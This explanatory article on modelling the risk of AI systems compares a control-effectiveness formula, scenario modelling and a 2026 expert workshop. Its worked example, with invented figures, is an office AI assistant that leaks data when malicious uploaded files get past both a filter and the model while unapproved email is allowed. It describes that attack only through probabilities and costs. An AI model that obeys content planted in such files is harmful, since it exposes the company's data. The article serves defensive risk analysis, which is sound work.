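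risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ K

K measures how much the controls help. It is the chance of catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. In a warehouse robot example covering 0.75 seconds, K is 1.527 and the chance with controls is 50.6%, so the controls reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 77% to 51%.

The paper's "composition theorem" applies to one path at a time, so it doesn't settle the dispute over adding risks. It states that a valid path has a well-defined score if every term in the formula has a value, and the proof consists of putting those values into the formula. The theorem doesn't show how to combine the scores of two paths, or what happens when one attack makes another easier. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the terms in the numerator as independent and that the theorem does not cover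 overlapping controls in multi-agent systems.

The formula can still represent an interaction if an analyst already knows about it and writes it as a single path. The attack that needs both uploads and unapproved email could be one such path. But the path's score would not be a price. Karim and colleagues say that the scores, such as 2,563,283 for the robot and 966,412 for a banking agent, are for comparison and do not represent money or physical loss.

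*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a more flexible way to calculate losses. The total can be a sum over the stages of a process or any other function of what happens at each stage, so a loss can depend on two stages failing together. Where data on AI are missing, Perrier suggests starting with data from a similar process and adding a small chance of an extreme failure. An analyst of the office assistant might start with the company's records of phishing emails. The result would depend on how closely the assistant's mistakes resemble those of employees.

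### Three estimates for the office assistant

The choice of method can change which fix a company buys. All the inputs in this example are invented. As before, a leak costs £100,000, and leaks occur by at most one route in any year.

The separate effects add up to £6,000 a year, including £2,000 from uploads and £3,000 from unapproved email. The measured interaction adds 14 percentage points of risk, or £14,000, which brings the total to £20,000 a year, or a 20% risk.

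The joint scenario follows the combined attack step by step. Outsiders upload four malicious files a year. The filter and the model each fail on 10% of such files, but their errors are correlated, so both fail on 3.7%. The chance that at least one of the four files causes a leak is 1 − 0.963⁴ = 14%. The total is again 20%, or £20,000.

The company is considering whether to restore the approval step, stop outside uploads, or replace the filter with one that still misses 10% of malicious files but fails independently of the model. The new filter would affect only the combined attack, reducing its chance of success to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% a year.

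| Fix | Yearly cost | Saving: sum | Saving: sum plus interaction | Saving: joint scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore approval | £18,000 | £3,000 | £17,000 | £17,000 |
| Stop uploads | £12,000 | £2,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Replace the filter | £5,000 | £0 | No estimate | £10,100 |

With the simple sum, the company would buy nothing, because every fix costs more than it saves. With the measured interaction, it would stop uploads, for a net gain of £4,000. With the joint scenario, it would replace the filter, for a net gain of £5,100. The last two methods give the same total risk but lead to different decisions, because the measured interaction compares only the presence and absence of uploads and unapproved email and so contains no information about the filter. Scoring the filter alone would not help, because the old and new filters have the same miss rate.

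The company can't add the savings from restoring approval and stopping uploads, because both fixes prevent the same combined attack.

The ranking depends on how many attacks the company expects. If malicious uploads rise from four a year to 16 and the other routes stay the same, the combined attack has a 45% chance of success. Stopping uploads then has a net gain of £35,300, restoring approval £30,300 and replacing the filter £25,400, so replacing the filter falls from first place to last. An analyst can calculate this by changing one number in the joint scenario, but can't work it out from the single figure of 14 points.

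If test runs showed the same rates as the example, testers would need about 600 runs of each of the four versions, or 2,400 in all, to estimate the interaction to within four points either way. Doing the same for all 45 pairs in a ten-component product would take 56 versions and 33,600 runs. At an invented price of 50p a run, one pair would cost £1,200 and all 45 would cost £16,800, which is more than the yearly cost of the combined attack. It makes more sense to search broadly with a covering array, then measure only the pairs that cause trouble or whose abilities look dangerous together. This is affordable for a product that changes once a year, but much less so for an agent that rewrites its own memory every day.

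### What the risk modellers could not resolve

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model the risks of advanced AI. The experts were mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, but many of the obstacles they named also apply to a company's AI assistant.

The number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of inputs. Doubling the inputs from five to ten raises it from ten to 45. Most current models assume the inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. But adding correlations means estimating more numbers, and if those estimates are very uncertain, the more realistic model may be no more reliable. In the office assistant example, the value of the new filter comes entirely from one correlation. If the old filter and the AI model already failed independently, replacing the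 filter would save nothing.

Most risk models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence. Participants generally wanted updates when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much stronger AI model, not only on set dates. They worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up. Few people know enough about both AI and the area at risk to supply good estimates. Language models could stand in for experts, but then the same kind of system that creates the risk would help measure it.

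Because lists of scenarios are incomplete, many estimates may be only lower bounds. Analysts also have little data to check their models against, since the worst events have not happened and records of smaller ones are patchy.

Jackson and colleagues see a partial solution, because the same fix may be best under models that give different estimates of a loss. For many decisions, that agreement matters more than an accurate total. The office assistant example shows that the best fix can differ between models, so a company would have to compare several to find out whether it does.

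It can also test part of a model without waiting for a loss. For the office assistant, testers could send the same malicious files to the model and to both filters, and count how often the model and each filter fail together. With joint miss rates of 3.7% and 1%, a thousand files should produce about 37 joint failures with the old filter and ten with the new one.
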